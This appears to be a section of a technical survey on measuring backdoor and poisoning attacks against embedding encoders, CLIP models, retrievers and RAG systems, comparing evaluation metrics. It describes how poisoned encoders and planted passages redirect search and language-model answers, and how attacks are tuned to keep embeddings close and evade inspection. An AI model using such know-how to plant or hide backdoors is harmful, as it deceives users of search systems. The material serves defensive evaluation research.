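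These tests assume that nobody has tried to influence the measure. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues retrained an image classifier to change the CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They pushed the values up or down across the whole network, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They could even shape the chart of layer-to-layer similarities into a Christmas tree. They warn against relying on CKA when a model's origin is unknown, as it is for many downloaded models. An attacker who controls the training could probably keep CKA with a clean model high in the same way that Struppek and colleagues kept the cosine distance low.

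Davari and colleagues also prove that moving a single input far enough can bring CKA close to zero, even if the others don't move. The proof lets the input move without limit, so the result matters less for CLIP, whose embeddings have length 1 and are never more than 2 apart.

### Crowded embedding spaces

Even a distance well above the clean–clean baseline can mean different things in different encoders. Many encoders produce anisotropic embeddings, which crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading over all directions. Unrelated texts then have a high cosine similarity, so texts with very different meanings can be only a small distance apart.

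*Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) reports the average cosine similarity between pairs of queries for five text encoders. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Encoder | Average similarity of two queries | Average distance | A shift of 0.10 as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.061 | 0.939 | 11% |
| BGE-base | 0.364 | 0.636 | 16% |
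| BGE-large | 0.416 | 0.584 | 17% |
| GTE-large | 0.719 | 0.281 | 36% |
| E5-large | 0.740 | 0.260 | 38% |

A clean–poisoned distance of 0.10 is about a tenth of the typical distance between two queries in MiniLM-L6, but more than a third of it in E5-large. Comparing the raw distances of attacks on these two encoders would therefore be misleading.

Dividing by the average distance between queries is a simple correction. Let $\bar c$ be the average similarity of two queries. With many queries of length 1, $\bar c$ is also the squared length of their average embedding, so in E5-large about 74% of each query's squared length is, on average, common to all queries. The part that distinguishes one query from another has an average squared length of only $1-\bar c$. If poisoning changes that part without changing its length, the cosine distance between its clean and poisoned versions is about

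$$\frac{D}{1-\bar c}$$

For $D=0.10$, this gives 0.11 (an angle of about 27 degrees) in MiniLM-L6 and 0.38 (about 52 degrees) in E5-large. The raw angle is 26 degrees in both.

The correction assumes that poisoning doesn't change the common part of the embeddings. An attack that pushes all queries in one direction does change it, so an evaluator should also compare the two encoders' average embeddings. Poisoning can also move embeddings closer together, so that $\bar c$ differs between the clean and poisoned encoders and the ratio no longer has a single denominator.

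## What other poisoned encoders show

The distance between clean and poisoned embeddings describes only the encoder, even after correction for drift, rotated axes and crowding. The attacker's gain also depends on how the rest of the system uses the embeddings. Studies of other poisoned encoders show how much that use matters, but their evidence about the distance is indirect because most of them measured outcomes instead.

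### One encoder, very different outcomes

Xiang and colleagues studied what happens when someone downloads a backdoored CLIP model and uses it for a task the attacker did not plan for. Their audit method, DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), keeps the poisoned model fixed and changes only the application. They reproduced five published attacks on one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, and ran the main tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Two of the attacks are called BadCLIP, so the table adds the first author's name.

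| Attack | Classification with one sentence per class | Classifier trained on image embeddings | Image–text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 |

In the two classification columns, each figure is the share of test pictures assigned to the attacker's class. A rate of about 0.10 means no effect, because a tenth of the pictures belong to that class. BadEncoder, Liang's BadCLIP and the attack by Carlini and Terzis succeed almost every time in classification and almost never in retrieval.

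The weights are identical in all three columns, so the distance over any fixed set of inputs is too. A single distance can't reflect a success rate that is 1.0 in one application and 0.0001 in another. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind when they used one set of rounded embeddings for both classification and search.

The retrieval figure is hard to interpret. Xiang and colleagues write that these attacks weaken when an application bypasses the image encoder, but CLIP search uses both encoders. The same attacks work on classification with one sentence per class, which also compares pictures with texts. The set-up of the retrieval test is a likelier reason, because a visual trigger has no effect if the user types an ordinary query and no picture in the collection carries the trigger. It is also unclear what 0.0001 measures, because the results table labels it only as "exposure",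 which under the paper's definitions could be Hit@K, mean reciprocal rank or another measure.

DIFE marks a test as not applicable when the trigger has no way into the application or the application has no output that would count as the attacker's target. This separates failed attacks from impossible ones. An evaluator can compute a distance in both cases, and it will look equally meaningful.

### Swapping clean and poisoned encoders

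Xiang and colleagues test which encoder carries a backdoor by pairing one encoder from the poisoned model with the other encoder from the clean model, a method they call branch swapping. The CLIP study by Yang and colleagues lacks this comparison. Its frozen-encoder test showed what each encoder could learn alone, but not what it contributed after joint training.

The table gives the attack's success for all four pairings. BadTextTower is an attack on the text encoder that Xiang and colleagues built themselves.

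| Attack | Both clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.0988 | 0.9998 | 0.0988 | 0.9998 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.0992 | 0.9993 | 0.0994 | 0.9994 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 0.0991 | 0.9999 | 0.0994 | 1.0000 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0013 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| BadTextTower | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.9910 | 0.9910 |

Write $a_{00}$ for the success rate with both encoders clean, $a_{10}$ with only the image encoder poisoned, $a_{01}$ with only the text encoder poisoned and $a_{11}$ with both poisoned. The share of the full effect that each encoder produces alone is

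$$V=\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}},\qquad T=\frac{a_{01}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}$$

For Liang's BadCLIP, $V$ is 0.9001/0.9002, or 0.9999, and $T$ is 0.0002. Restoring the clean image encoder removes almost all of the attack's effect, while restoring the clean text encoder changes almost nothing. In the frozen-encoder test, by contrast, either encoder could produce almost the whole effect.

This result doesn't establish which encoder carries the attack by Yang and colleagues. The first three attacks in the table use a trigger in the picture, which the text encoder never processes, so it is unsurprising that the image encoder carries them. Yang and colleagues' attack redirects sheep captions to aeroplane pictures without a trigger, so both encoders could contribute.

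Swapping also works only if the clean and poisoned encoders still share axes. If training had rotated the embeddings of both poisoned encoders in the same way, the poisoned model would work normally, but each of its encoders would fail when paired with a clean one. All of these models started from the same weights, and the scores near 1.0 with a swapped encoder suggest that the axes still matched.

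The shares $V$ and $T$ are meaningless when there is no effect to divide, so Xiang and colleagues require $a_{11}$ and $a_{00}$ to differ by at least 0.05. For ToxicTextCLIP the difference is only 0.0004, yet the formulas for $V$ and $T$ would still give each encoder a share of one half.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoning captions did not give the attacker control through the text encoder. Tuning ToxicTextCLIP's settings raised Hit@5 on its own test from 0.075 to 0.215 but produced no gain in other text-based searches. One of those other tests, which reordered a fixed list of candidates, could hardly have shown a gain. For the original version of the attack, the target already ranked first in 98.5% of cases in the reference condition, so the rate could rise by at most 1.5 percentage points, and it fell by 2.5. For BadTextTower, the same type of test started at 3.5%, which left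 room for a rise to 100%.

BadTextTower succeeded in every text-based application tested. In classification, 99.1% of aeroplane pictures matched a triggered text about cars. In a search for a specific target, the target always came first. On COCO, the trigger raised the target's Hit@1 by 52.5 percentage points. When the poisoned CLIP model chose among pictures from an unmodified image generator, it picked the target 75.2 percentage points more often than a clean model did.

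The attack changes only the text encoder's weights, so the distance between the image encoder's clean and poisoned embeddings is zero for every picture. Measuring each encoder's distance separately would identify the affected one here without running any searches. This comparison is much harder to interpret when training has changed both encoders, as in the CLIP study.

Bai's BadCLIP shows the limits of looking at either encoder alone, because the attack needs both a trigger in the picture and a specially learned prompt. It succeeded on every test picture when both were present, but its success rate with only one was about 0.10, the same as with neither. Prompt learning usually leaves the encoders' weights unchanged, in which case the distance between clean and poisoned embeddings would be zero for any fixed input.

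The score of 1.0000 for Bai's attack in the classifier column is puzzling, because a classifier trained on image embeddings has no obvious use for a learned prompt. Xiang and colleagues say the attack was originally tested on downstream classification with the prompt and trigger together, so the score may come from that test.

### Drift on prompts without the trigger

In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) measured the distance between clean and poisoned embeddings, which they call the Semantic Drift Score. They focused mainly on prompts that contain no trigger but are close in meaning to the attacker's target. They reproduced a version of the attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* in which the trigger changes the style of the generated picture, for instance by making it black and white, but not its subject.

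The test prompts combined 20 subjects, such as "a cat" or "a bridge", with six descriptions of the target style, such as "grayscale photo". The 120 control prompts combined the same subjects with neutral descriptions, such as "studio photo". A second test used blurry pictures as the target, and a third used dogs, with related prompts that named puppies and various breeds.

| Attacker's target | Mean distance of related prompts, divided by that of controls |
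|---|---|
| Black-and-white pictures | 9.43 |
| Blurry pictures | 3.17 |
| Dogs | 1.50 |

In all three cases, prompts related to the target moved further than the controls, even without the trigger. For the black-and-white attack, prompts with the trigger moved further still. Chen and Zhu found the same order with Nightshade, an attack that poisons image generators with mislabelled pictures.

These results help explain the small distances that Struppek and colleagues reported. Very few general captions are about black-and-white photographs, so the average distance can stay at 0.02 while the embeddings of those few captions move much further. Measuring the distance near the target shows this local change, but the evaluator has to know or guess the target.

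A ratio also doesn't show the absolute size of the distances. A ratio of 9.43 could come from distances of about 0.02 and 0.002, or 0.2 and 0.02, which would have very different consequences.

The control prompts pass through the same poisoned encoder as the related ones, so comparing the two groups removes drift that affects all prompts equally. Style prompts might still drift more than neutral ones in any fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't rule this out. Testing for it would require running both groups through an encoder fine-tuned without a backdoor. Chen and Zhu used such an encoder as a reference for the generated pictures, but relied on the control prompts when comparing distances.

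The distances also varied much more among related prompts than among controls. Most controls stayed near zero, while some related prompts moved far more than the average. These prompts are the most likely to produce the wrong picture for a user, but a mean doesn't show them, so the upper percentiles are worth reporting too.

### The shape of the drift

Chen and Zhu also examined how the shift changes from one prompt to its neighbours. Let $d(x)=\tilde E(x)-E(x)$ be the displacement of prompt $x$, with $E$ for the clean encoder and $\tilde E$ for the backdoored one. For a neighbour that differs from $x_0$ by a small step $h$, they approximate the change in displacement as

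$$d(x_0+h)-d(x_0)\approx J\,h$$

The Jacobian $J$ describes how quickly the displacement changes around $x_0$. If $J$ is zero, the whole neighbourhood moves together and keeps its arrangement, while a large $J$ means that prompts with nearly the same meaning move differently.

They estimated the size of this effect by dividing the difference between two prompts' displacements by their distance in the clean encoder, then averaging over neighbours. If two prompts start 0.20 apart and their displacements differ by 0.10, the result is 0.5. If both move by the same vector, the result is 0, however far they move. The values were higher around black-and-white prompts than around controls.

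The choice of prompts may explain part of that difference. The style descriptions include both "black and white photo" and "black-and-white photo", which a clean encoder probably places very close together. Dividing by such a small distance gives a large value even if the displacements differ only slightly. The neutral descriptions, such as "portrait photo" and "close-up photo", differ more in meaning.

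Another measure shows how many directions the differences between neighbours occupy. Put these differences in displacement in the rows of a matrix with singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ The share of their variation that lies in the two main directions is

$$\text{EVR@2}=\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

With singular values of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the two largest account for 13/15, or 0.87, of the sum of squares. This share was higher around the black-and-white prompts than around the controls, a pattern Chen and Zhu describe as a low-rank deformation. The dog attack spread the encoder's changes over more directions.

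This matters for search because a target gains on its competitor only if the query moves along the line between them. A shift confined to a few directions could help the attacker's target for a whole group of queries or for none. Chen and Zhu report no retrieval results, so their data don't show which happens.

One of their experiments also counts against using the largest distance to locate the target. They tested Noisy Alignment, which attacks an image encoder trained without captions, and targeted the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. They aligned the clean and poisoned encoders with a Procrustes rotation fitted to unrelated pictures, then measured the distances. The embeddings of other birds moved slightly further than those of lorikeets.

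Chen and Zhu attribute this to the attack's training, which pulls attacked pictures towards a fixed target. The target itself moves little, while the embeddings around it are pushed away. An investigator who searched for the class with the largest distance would have found a class near the target instead of the target itself.

### What attack success rate leaves out

The drift near the target had visible effects. When prompted for a black-and-white photo of a cat, without a trigger, the backdoored model produced a colour picture. To measure such failures, Chen and Zhu generated pictures with the clean and the backdoored model from the same random seeds, then used a separate, clean CLIP model to score how well each picture matched its prompt.

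For black-and-white prompts, the backdoor lowered the score by up to about 0.10, a third of the usual value of about 0.30. The controls hardly changed, and the difference between the groups was significant ($t=-3.61$, $p<0.001$).

Attack success rate doesn't measure this damage because it counts only attacked inputs. If a backdoor succeeded on 95% of triggered prompts in two encoders but ruined black-and-white photography in only one of them, both would have the same success rate. Chen and Zhu give no success rates of their own, so they argue this point without testing it, but the logic is sound, and it is the best argument for continuing to measure the distance.

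The argument also applies to evaluating defences. T2IShield, a defence for image generators, finds the trigger and edits the model so that the trigger has no effect. According to Chen and Zhu, this would reduce attack success but leave the embeddings of other prompts where the backdoor moved them. They infer this from what the defence aims to change and do not report distances after applying it. If they are right, a defended encoder could have an attack success rate of zero and still work badly for ordinary users.

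In both cases, the distance measures side effects. This agrees with Struppek and colleagues, who treat it as a sign of lost utility, and does not support using it to measure attack strength. A utility test restricted to prompts near the target would also detect the damage, as the CLIP scores did, but the distance takes less computation because it requires no generated pictures.

It can also raise a false alarm. In the dog attack, related prompts had 1.5 times the distance of the controls, but the CLIP scores of the two groups did not differ significantly ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu point to worse results among the most affected prompts:

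| Percentile of the change in CLIP score | Dog-related prompts | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | −0.0185 | −0.0126 |
| 5th | −0.0261 | −0.0229 |
| 1st | −0.0415 | −0.0423 |

These figures are weak evidence of damage. With 120 prompts in a group, the 5th percentile depends on about six prompts and the 1st on one or two. At the 1st percentile, the controls did slightly worse than the dog-related prompts.

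### Large shifts and ordinary search

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) give indirect evidence in *DisarmRAG* that large shifts harm a search engine. They studied an attack that alters a text retriever so that chosen questions bring up a planted passage, which a language model then reads. Their full method limits how far the embedding of an attacked question can move. To test the limit, they removed it and measured Recall@100, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results, on ordinary questions. They also tested a simpler variant that trains the retriever directly on cosine similarity.

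The table shows selected results. The paper calls the changes relative, but the table presents them as percentage-point differences because that is what they match for the full method.

| Test collection | Unmodified retriever | Full method | Without the limit | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 93.6% | −0.4 | −59.1 | −77.1 |
| HotpotQA | 70.6% | −0.4 | −63.9 | −69.5 |
| Natural Questions | 77.3% | −1.1 | −67.2 | −73.5 |
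| SciFact | 92.6% | +0.3 | −34.9 | −32.3 |
| Webis | 37.4% | −0.9 | −30.6 | −33.9 |

Without the limit, recall on Natural Questions fell from 77% to about 10%. The limit applied to the attacked question, but removing it damaged searches for unrelated questions. This suggests that an encoder can't easily move one embedding a long way without moving many others. The variant in the last column also differs from the full method in other ways, so its losses of up to 77 points may not come only from removing the limit.

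The comparison includes neither the distances between clean and poisoned embeddings nor the variants' attack success, so it can't show how far ordinary questions moved or whether the larger shifts strengthened the attack. On Natural Questions, retrieval couldn't improve because, with the limit in place, the planted passage already appeared in the first five results for every attacked question.

Dai and colleagues also altered one retriever for several questions at once, and their results show that damage and success can move in opposite directions. The figures below are for Natural Questions. The last column is the share of attacked questions for which the language model gave the attacker's answer without also giving the correct one.

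| Attacked questions | Change in ordinary Recall@100 | Planted passage in the first five | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | 100% | 94% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | −1.4 | 97% | 84% |
| 20 | −3.4 | 97% | 82% |
| 25 | −3.6 | 96% | 78% |

When the number of targeted questions rose from one to 25, the loss in ordinary search roughly tripled and the success rate per question fell by 16 points to 78%. If the distance on ordinary questions grew along with the damage, it would be largest where the success rate was lowest. However, the retriever that targets 25 questions succeeds on about 20 of them, while the one that targets a single question can succeed on at most one, so which attack is stronger depends on whether the evaluator counts the success rate or the total number of successes.

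Ordinary search can improve after an attack. Dai and colleagues also tested TrojanRAG, an earlier attack on retrievers. The poisoned retriever's Recall@100 was 2.3 points higher than the unmodified one's on Natural Questions, but about 7 points lower on two other collections. Recall can rise only if some embeddings move, so movement alone doesn't establish harm. The gain may have come from further training on questions similar to those in the test.

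### An attack that keeps embeddings close

Attackers who expect someone to inspect the embeddings can design the attack to change them as little as possible. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2024) splits a backdoor between the text encoder and the image generator of Stable Diffusion. The poisoned encoder slightly changes the embedding of a prompt containing the trigger, and only the matching poisoned generator responds to that change.

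One paper reports the similarity between embeddings of prompts with and without the trigger. It was 0.93 for the paper's own attack, 0.83 for BAGM, another attack on image generators, and 0.26 for the attack in *Rickrolling the Artist*. The paper does not specify whether these are cosine similarities from the poisoned encoders. If they are, the cosine distances are 0.07, 0.17 and 0.74. These distances measure how far the trigger moves a prompt's embedding, not how far apart the clean and poisoned embeddings are.

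Despite the small displacement, the attack produced pictures in the attacker's style for about 94% of triggered prompts. The text encoder only supplies a signal, so its embedding doesn't have to come close to the target. The argument that a successful attack must move an input most of the way to its target therefore applies only when the rest of the system is clean.

Jiang and colleagues say the same text encoder has no harmful effect with an ordinary image generator. They support this with sample pictures but do not report a success rate for that combination. If they are right, the same embeddings lead to a success rate of about 94% with one generator and close to zero with another.

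Averaging across a prompt's vectors may also make the change look small. Stable Diffusion's text encoder passes the generator 77 vectors per prompt, and the attack aims to alter only one of them. Rotating that vector by 90 degrees and leaving the rest unchanged would lower the average cosine similarity by only 0.013. Comparing the vectors one by one would reveal the change.

Jiang and colleagues' own tests of detectors don't support their claim that the high similarity shows their attack is harder to detect. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, for one version of T2IShield's detector.

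| Attack | Trigger changes the style | Trigger replaces the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 14.3 | 97.5 |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 15.7 | 97.6 |

T2IShield detected both attacks almost equally well, despite the large difference in embedding similarity. Its success depended on how much of the picture the trigger changed. T2IShield examines how the image generator distributes its attention over the words of a prompt, so keeping the poisoned embedding close to the clean one does little to hide an attack from it. A detector that compared embeddings might give a different result.

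### Attacks with a distance of zero

Corpus poisoning leaves the encoder unchanged, so its clean–poisoned distance is always zero, but its success varies. Dai and colleagues tested five such attacks on an unmodified Contriever as baselines for their own method. They measured how many of the malicious passages for each question the retriever returned.

| Attack on the collection | Malicious passages retrieved | Clean–poisoned distance |
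|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 48% | 0 |
| Disinformation | 80% | 0 |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 96% | 0 |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 100% | 0 |
| GASLITE | 100% | 0 |

Retrieval success ranges from 48% to 100% across the attacks, while the cosine distance stays the same. An evaluator would have to compare the queries' embeddings with those of the planted passages to tell the attacks apart.

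Some backdoors have a distance of zero on ordinary inputs only. Chen and Zhu tested one that learns a new embedding for a single word and freezes the rest of the text encoder. A prompt without that word should get the same embedding as before, so no set of ordinary prompts could expose the backdoor. Pictures generated from such prompts matched the prompts about as well as before, apart from a few outliers. Since the embeddings should be identical, the outliers probably have another cause, such as small differences between runs of the image generator. Such differences could also explain the low scores of a few prompts in the dog attack.

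Even when the retriever returns every planted passage, the language model that reads them may not give the attacker's answer. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the retriever returned all of GASLITE's passages. The language model DeepSeek V3 gave the attacker's answer in 80% of cases when the prompt asked only for short answers, but in 18% when the prompt told it to check the passages and use its own knowledge. The encoder, its embeddings and the planted passages were the same in both tests.

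## Measures that follow attack success

To succeed, an attack on a search system has to move the query's embedding close enough to the target's that the target outscores its competitors and enters the results. If a language model reads those results, its answer also has to change. An evaluator can measure success at each of these stages. Measures from later stages are closer to what the attacker wants, but they require running more of the system.

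### Target similarity

If the attacker has a set $R$ of target items, the target similarity of an attacked input $x$ becomes an average:

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\cos\big(\tilde E(x),\tilde E(r)\big)$$

Computing it requires the attacked inputs, the targets and the poisoned encoder, but not a collection to search. Unlike in *Rickrolling the Artist*, both embeddings come from the poisoned model, because the deployed system compares embeddings from that model.

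*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) reports both embedding similarity and success rate for three attacks, two of which, Witches' Brew and Interpolation Consistency Poisoning, are adapted from earlier work. The attacks poison the unlabelled pictures used to train an image encoder. Each aims to make a classifier built on the encoder's embeddings assign one chosen picture to a class of the attacker's choice. The paper measures similarity as the average between the chosen picture's embedding and those of reference pictures from the target class. The success rate is the share of ten trials in which the classifier made the intended mistake.

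| Attack | Average target similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | not reported |
| Witches' Brew | 0.257 | 0.1 |
| Interpolation Consistency Poisoning | 0.463 | 0.5 |
| PoisonedEncoder | 0.689 | 0.8 |

In every pair of attacks, the one with the higher similarity also had the higher success rate. This evidence is stronger than any for the clean–poisoned distance, but it covers only three attacks with ten trials each. If two attacks were equally strong, a gap at least as wide as eight successes against five would occur about 35% of the time. Only the difference between the weakest and the strongest attack is clear.

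The single success for Witches' Brew may have been due to chance. Without an attack, the classifier was right 71.8% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly, it would assign a picture to a particular wrong class about 3% of the time, and the chance of at least one accidental success in ten trials would be about 27%. The rise in similarity from 0.183 to 0.257 may therefore not have caused the success.

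Similarity also does not measure how well the downstream classifier uses the embeddings. When Liu and colleagues tested each target class separately, the attack's success rate was 1.00 for most classes but only 0.11 for dogs. They attribute this to the classifier, which recognised just 49.5% of ordinary dog pictures. If they are right, the encoder could have embedded the chosen picture close to dog pictures without the classifier labelling it a dog. They do not report the similarities for individual classes that would confirm this.

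A related measure tracks the change in similarity relative to a clean encoder. Qian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *EmInspector*, studied backdoors in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. They added up the cosine similarities between pictures of the target class and pictures of other classes, once with a clean encoder ($g_c$) and once with a backdoored one ($g_b$), and computed

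$$\delta=\frac{g_b-g_c}{g_c}\times100\%$$

Although $g$ is called the "gap" between the classes, it is a sum of similarities, so a positive $\delta$ means the classes have moved closer together.

On CIFAR10, $\delta$ was positive, which means the backdoor pulled other classes towards the target. During backdoor training, $\delta$ rose and then fell to a stable level. Qian and colleagues explain that the encoder initially relies on the rest of the picture and only later on the trigger. Their test pictures contain no trigger, so $\delta$ measures a side effect of the backdoor. If their explanation is correct, $\delta$ falls in the later epochs while the trigger's influence is still growing. An evaluator who wants to follow the attack itself should compute the change on triggered pictures.

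Dividing by $g_c$ also makes $\delta$ larger for the same rise in average similarity when $g_c$ is small. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 gives a $\delta$ of 100%, but a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 gives only 10%. Subtracting the clean value without dividing avoids this problem.

Even on the right inputs, target similarity doesn't show how the target ranks against other candidates. In the CLIP study by Yang and colleagues, correct caption–picture pairs had a similarity of about 0.25, so a target at 0.30 could well rank first. In the text encoder E5-large, two queries have an average similarity of 0.74, so an item at 0.30 would probably rank near the bottom. Poisoning can also push all of an encoder's embeddings closer together, which raises the target's similarity without improving its rank.

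Averaging similarity over several targets can also be misleading. Two targets with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two at 0.5, but a search succeeds as soon as one target ranks high enough. The highest similarity is therefore more relevant to search than the average.

### Margin at K

The margin at K adds the competitors. Let $s(q,a)$ be the score of item $a$ for query $q$, let $T$ be the set of targets, and let $n_K(q)$ be the $K$th-highest score among all the other items. Then

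$$M_K(q)=\max_{t\in T}s(q,t)-n_K(q)$$

Suppose the best target scores 0.31 and the other items score 0.35, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.28. The margin is −0.04 at $K=1$, −0.02 at $K=2$ and +0.01 at $K=3$. The target ranks third, so the query is a hit for $K=3$ but not for $K=1$ or $K=2$.

The sign of the margin matches the hit in this way except when scores tie. To prove this, let $b$ be the number of non-target items that score higher than the best target. No other target scores higher, so the best target's rank is $b+1$, and the query is a hit exactly when $b\le K-1$.

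- If $M_K(q)>0$, the $K$th-highest non-target scores below the best target. At most $K-1$ non-targets can then score above it, so $b\le K-1$ and the query is a hit.
- If $M_K(q)<0$, at least $K$ non-targets score above the best target, so $b\ge K$ and the query is a miss.

If the margin is zero, the outcome depends on how the search engine breaks ties. The share of queries with a positive margin is Hit@K, and the smallest $K$ that gives a positive margin is the rank of the best target.

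Unlike a hit, the margin changes gradually. If no score changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the margin changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. The margin therefore reflects changes too small to alter a ranking, as the clean–poisoned distance does. However, rotating both encoders together or adding the same amount to every score leaves the margin unchanged.

$M_{10}$ is useful for judging defences because it can distinguish between those with the same Hit@10. Suppose two defences both reduce Hit@10 to zero, but the attacked queries have a typical $M_{10}$ of −0.002 under the first and −0.15 under the second. Under the first defence, the target is just outside the first ten results, and a slight rewording of the query could bring it back.

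The margin takes about as much computation as Hit@K, but the search engine has to return scores as well as the ranking. If the target ranks too low to appear in the results, the evaluator can compute its score separately with one dot product.

The average margin can be misleading. Four queries with margins of −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and +0.10 have a positive average, although three of them are misses. Reversing all the signs gives a negative average and three hits. Reporting the median and the share of positive margins avoids this problem.

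Margins from different encoders are also hard to compare because some encoders crowd their embeddings more than others. One may place dozens of items within 0.01 of one another, while another places only two that close. Dividing each margin by the standard deviation of the non-target scores for the same query puts the margins on a more similar scale.

### Why Hit@1 and MinRank can disagree

Ranks are closer still to what users see, but different summaries of the same ranks can favour different attacks. Suppose two attacks produce the following best target ranks on five queries:

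| | Best target ranks | Hit@1 | Hit@3 | Hit@5 | Mean MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 1, 1, 20, 27 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Attack B | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3 |

Attack A is stronger by Hit@1 and attack B by MinRank. The reason is that mean MinRank adds up the misses at every possible cutoff. A query whose best target has rank $r$ is a miss for each cutoff $k$ from 0 to $r-1$, which makes $r$ misses. Averaging over queries in a collection of $N$ items gives

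$$\text{mean MinRank}=\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\big(1-\text{Hit@}k\big)$$

where Hit@0 is zero. Hit@1 affects only one term of this sum. For attack A, the cutoffs from 1 to 26 contribute 9 of the total of 10, and all of those misses come from the two queries with ranks of 20 and 27.

The formula also implies that if one attack's Hit@K is at least as high as the other's at every K, its mean MinRank can't be worse. Hit@1 and MinRank can therefore give different rankings only if the attack with the lower Hit@1 has the higher Hit@K at some larger K. Here the order reverses between K = 2 and K = 3. In the CLIP study, the order of the text-only and image-only models on Flickr-PASCAL also reversed between Hit@1 and Hit@5.

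Reporting Hit@K at several cutoffs makes such a crossing visible. A single cutoff should match the number of results shown to a user or passed to a language model. Mean MinRank has no cutoff, and a single failed query can dominate it. In a collection of a million pictures, one target at rank 500,000 would add 5,000 to the mean over 100 queries, even if the other 99 attacks put the target first.

Neither measure shows whether the correct result is still retrieved. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a text retriever with a backdoor triggered by grammatical errors. It defines safe retrieval accuracy as the share of queries for which the first K results contain the correct passage and none of the attacker's passages. The table shows its results for TriviaQA questions with grammatical errors.

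| Share of queries | First 5 results | First 50 results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage present | 57.6% | 77.4% |
| Attacker's passage present | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| Correct passage present, attacker's absent | 39.9% | 22.3% |

A longer list of results is more likely to contain the correct passage, but also more likely to contain one of the attacker's. Both appear in the first five results for about 18% of queries and in the first 50 for 55% (the first row minus the last). For those queries, the ranking alone can't determine what a language model will answer.

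### How much of the list is malicious

Hit@K counts one malicious result in ten and ten in ten as the same success. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, use a measure that separates them. Their attack is a form of corpus poisoning that adds malicious vectors directly to the search engine's database. If $m_K(q)$ is the number of malicious items in the first K results for query $q$, malicious occupancy is

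$$\text{MO@}K=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{m_K(q)}{K}$$

where $Q$ is the set of test queries. They also report the first poisoned rank, which is the position of the highest malicious item among the first K results. It resembles MinRank, but they define its average over only those queries that returned a malicious item.

The table shows three of their results for exact search with $K=10$. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

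| Collection and encoder | Queries with a malicious result | Malicious occupancy | First poisoned rank | Malicious results per affected query | Highest possible first poisoned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 93.4% | 77.0% | 3.10 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Natural Questions, BGE | 80.3% | 57.9% | 4.90 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| MS MARCO, BGE | 46.2% | 29.6% | 7.42 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

On MS MARCO, the attack reached fewer than half of the queries, but it filled more than six of the ten places on average for the queries it reached. Both the hit rate and the occupancy are needed to show this.

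The reported first poisoned ranks can't be averages over affected queries only. If $m$ of the top ten results are malicious, the first must appear at rank $11-m$ or better. Affected queries on MS MARCO have an average of 6.4 malicious results, so their average first rank can be at most 4.6, but the paper reports 7.42. The most likely explanation is that the average also included queries with no malicious results in the top ten, perhaps counted as rank 10 or 11. If so, the reported values combine how often the attack succeeds with how high the malicious results rank.

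The written definition of first poisoned rank leaves out the misses. An attack that reaches first place for one query in a hundred and fails on the rest would therefore have a perfect rank of 1, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the hit rate.

Occupancy depends on how many items the attacker planted. A single malicious document can fill at most one of ten places, so an MO@10 of 10% is a complete success for an attack with one document but a weak result for an attack with a thousand. Occupancy also counts a malicious item in first place the same as one in tenth, although a user is much more likely to notice the first.

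Occupancy can also mislead when a filter shortens the list of results but the malicious count is still divided by the original length. Li and colleagues tested a filter that flagged 73.7% of the malicious vectors among the results. Removing that share from a list of ten results, 7.7 of them malicious, would leave about two malicious results, and occupancy would fall from 77% to 20%. But at most 4.3 results would remain in total, so nearly half of the results passed to the language model would still be malicious.

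A low occupancy can also mean that the search engine has stopped working. Li and colleagues applied three methods that transform the embeddings so that no item is close to a disproportionate number of queries. The results for HotpotQA with Contriever were:

| Transformation | Malicious occupancy, first ten results | Recall, first ten results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | not reported |
| Z-score normalisation | 83.1% | 85.8% |
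| Centred length normalisation | 1.7% | 58.7% |
| noHub | 0.7% | 5.5% |

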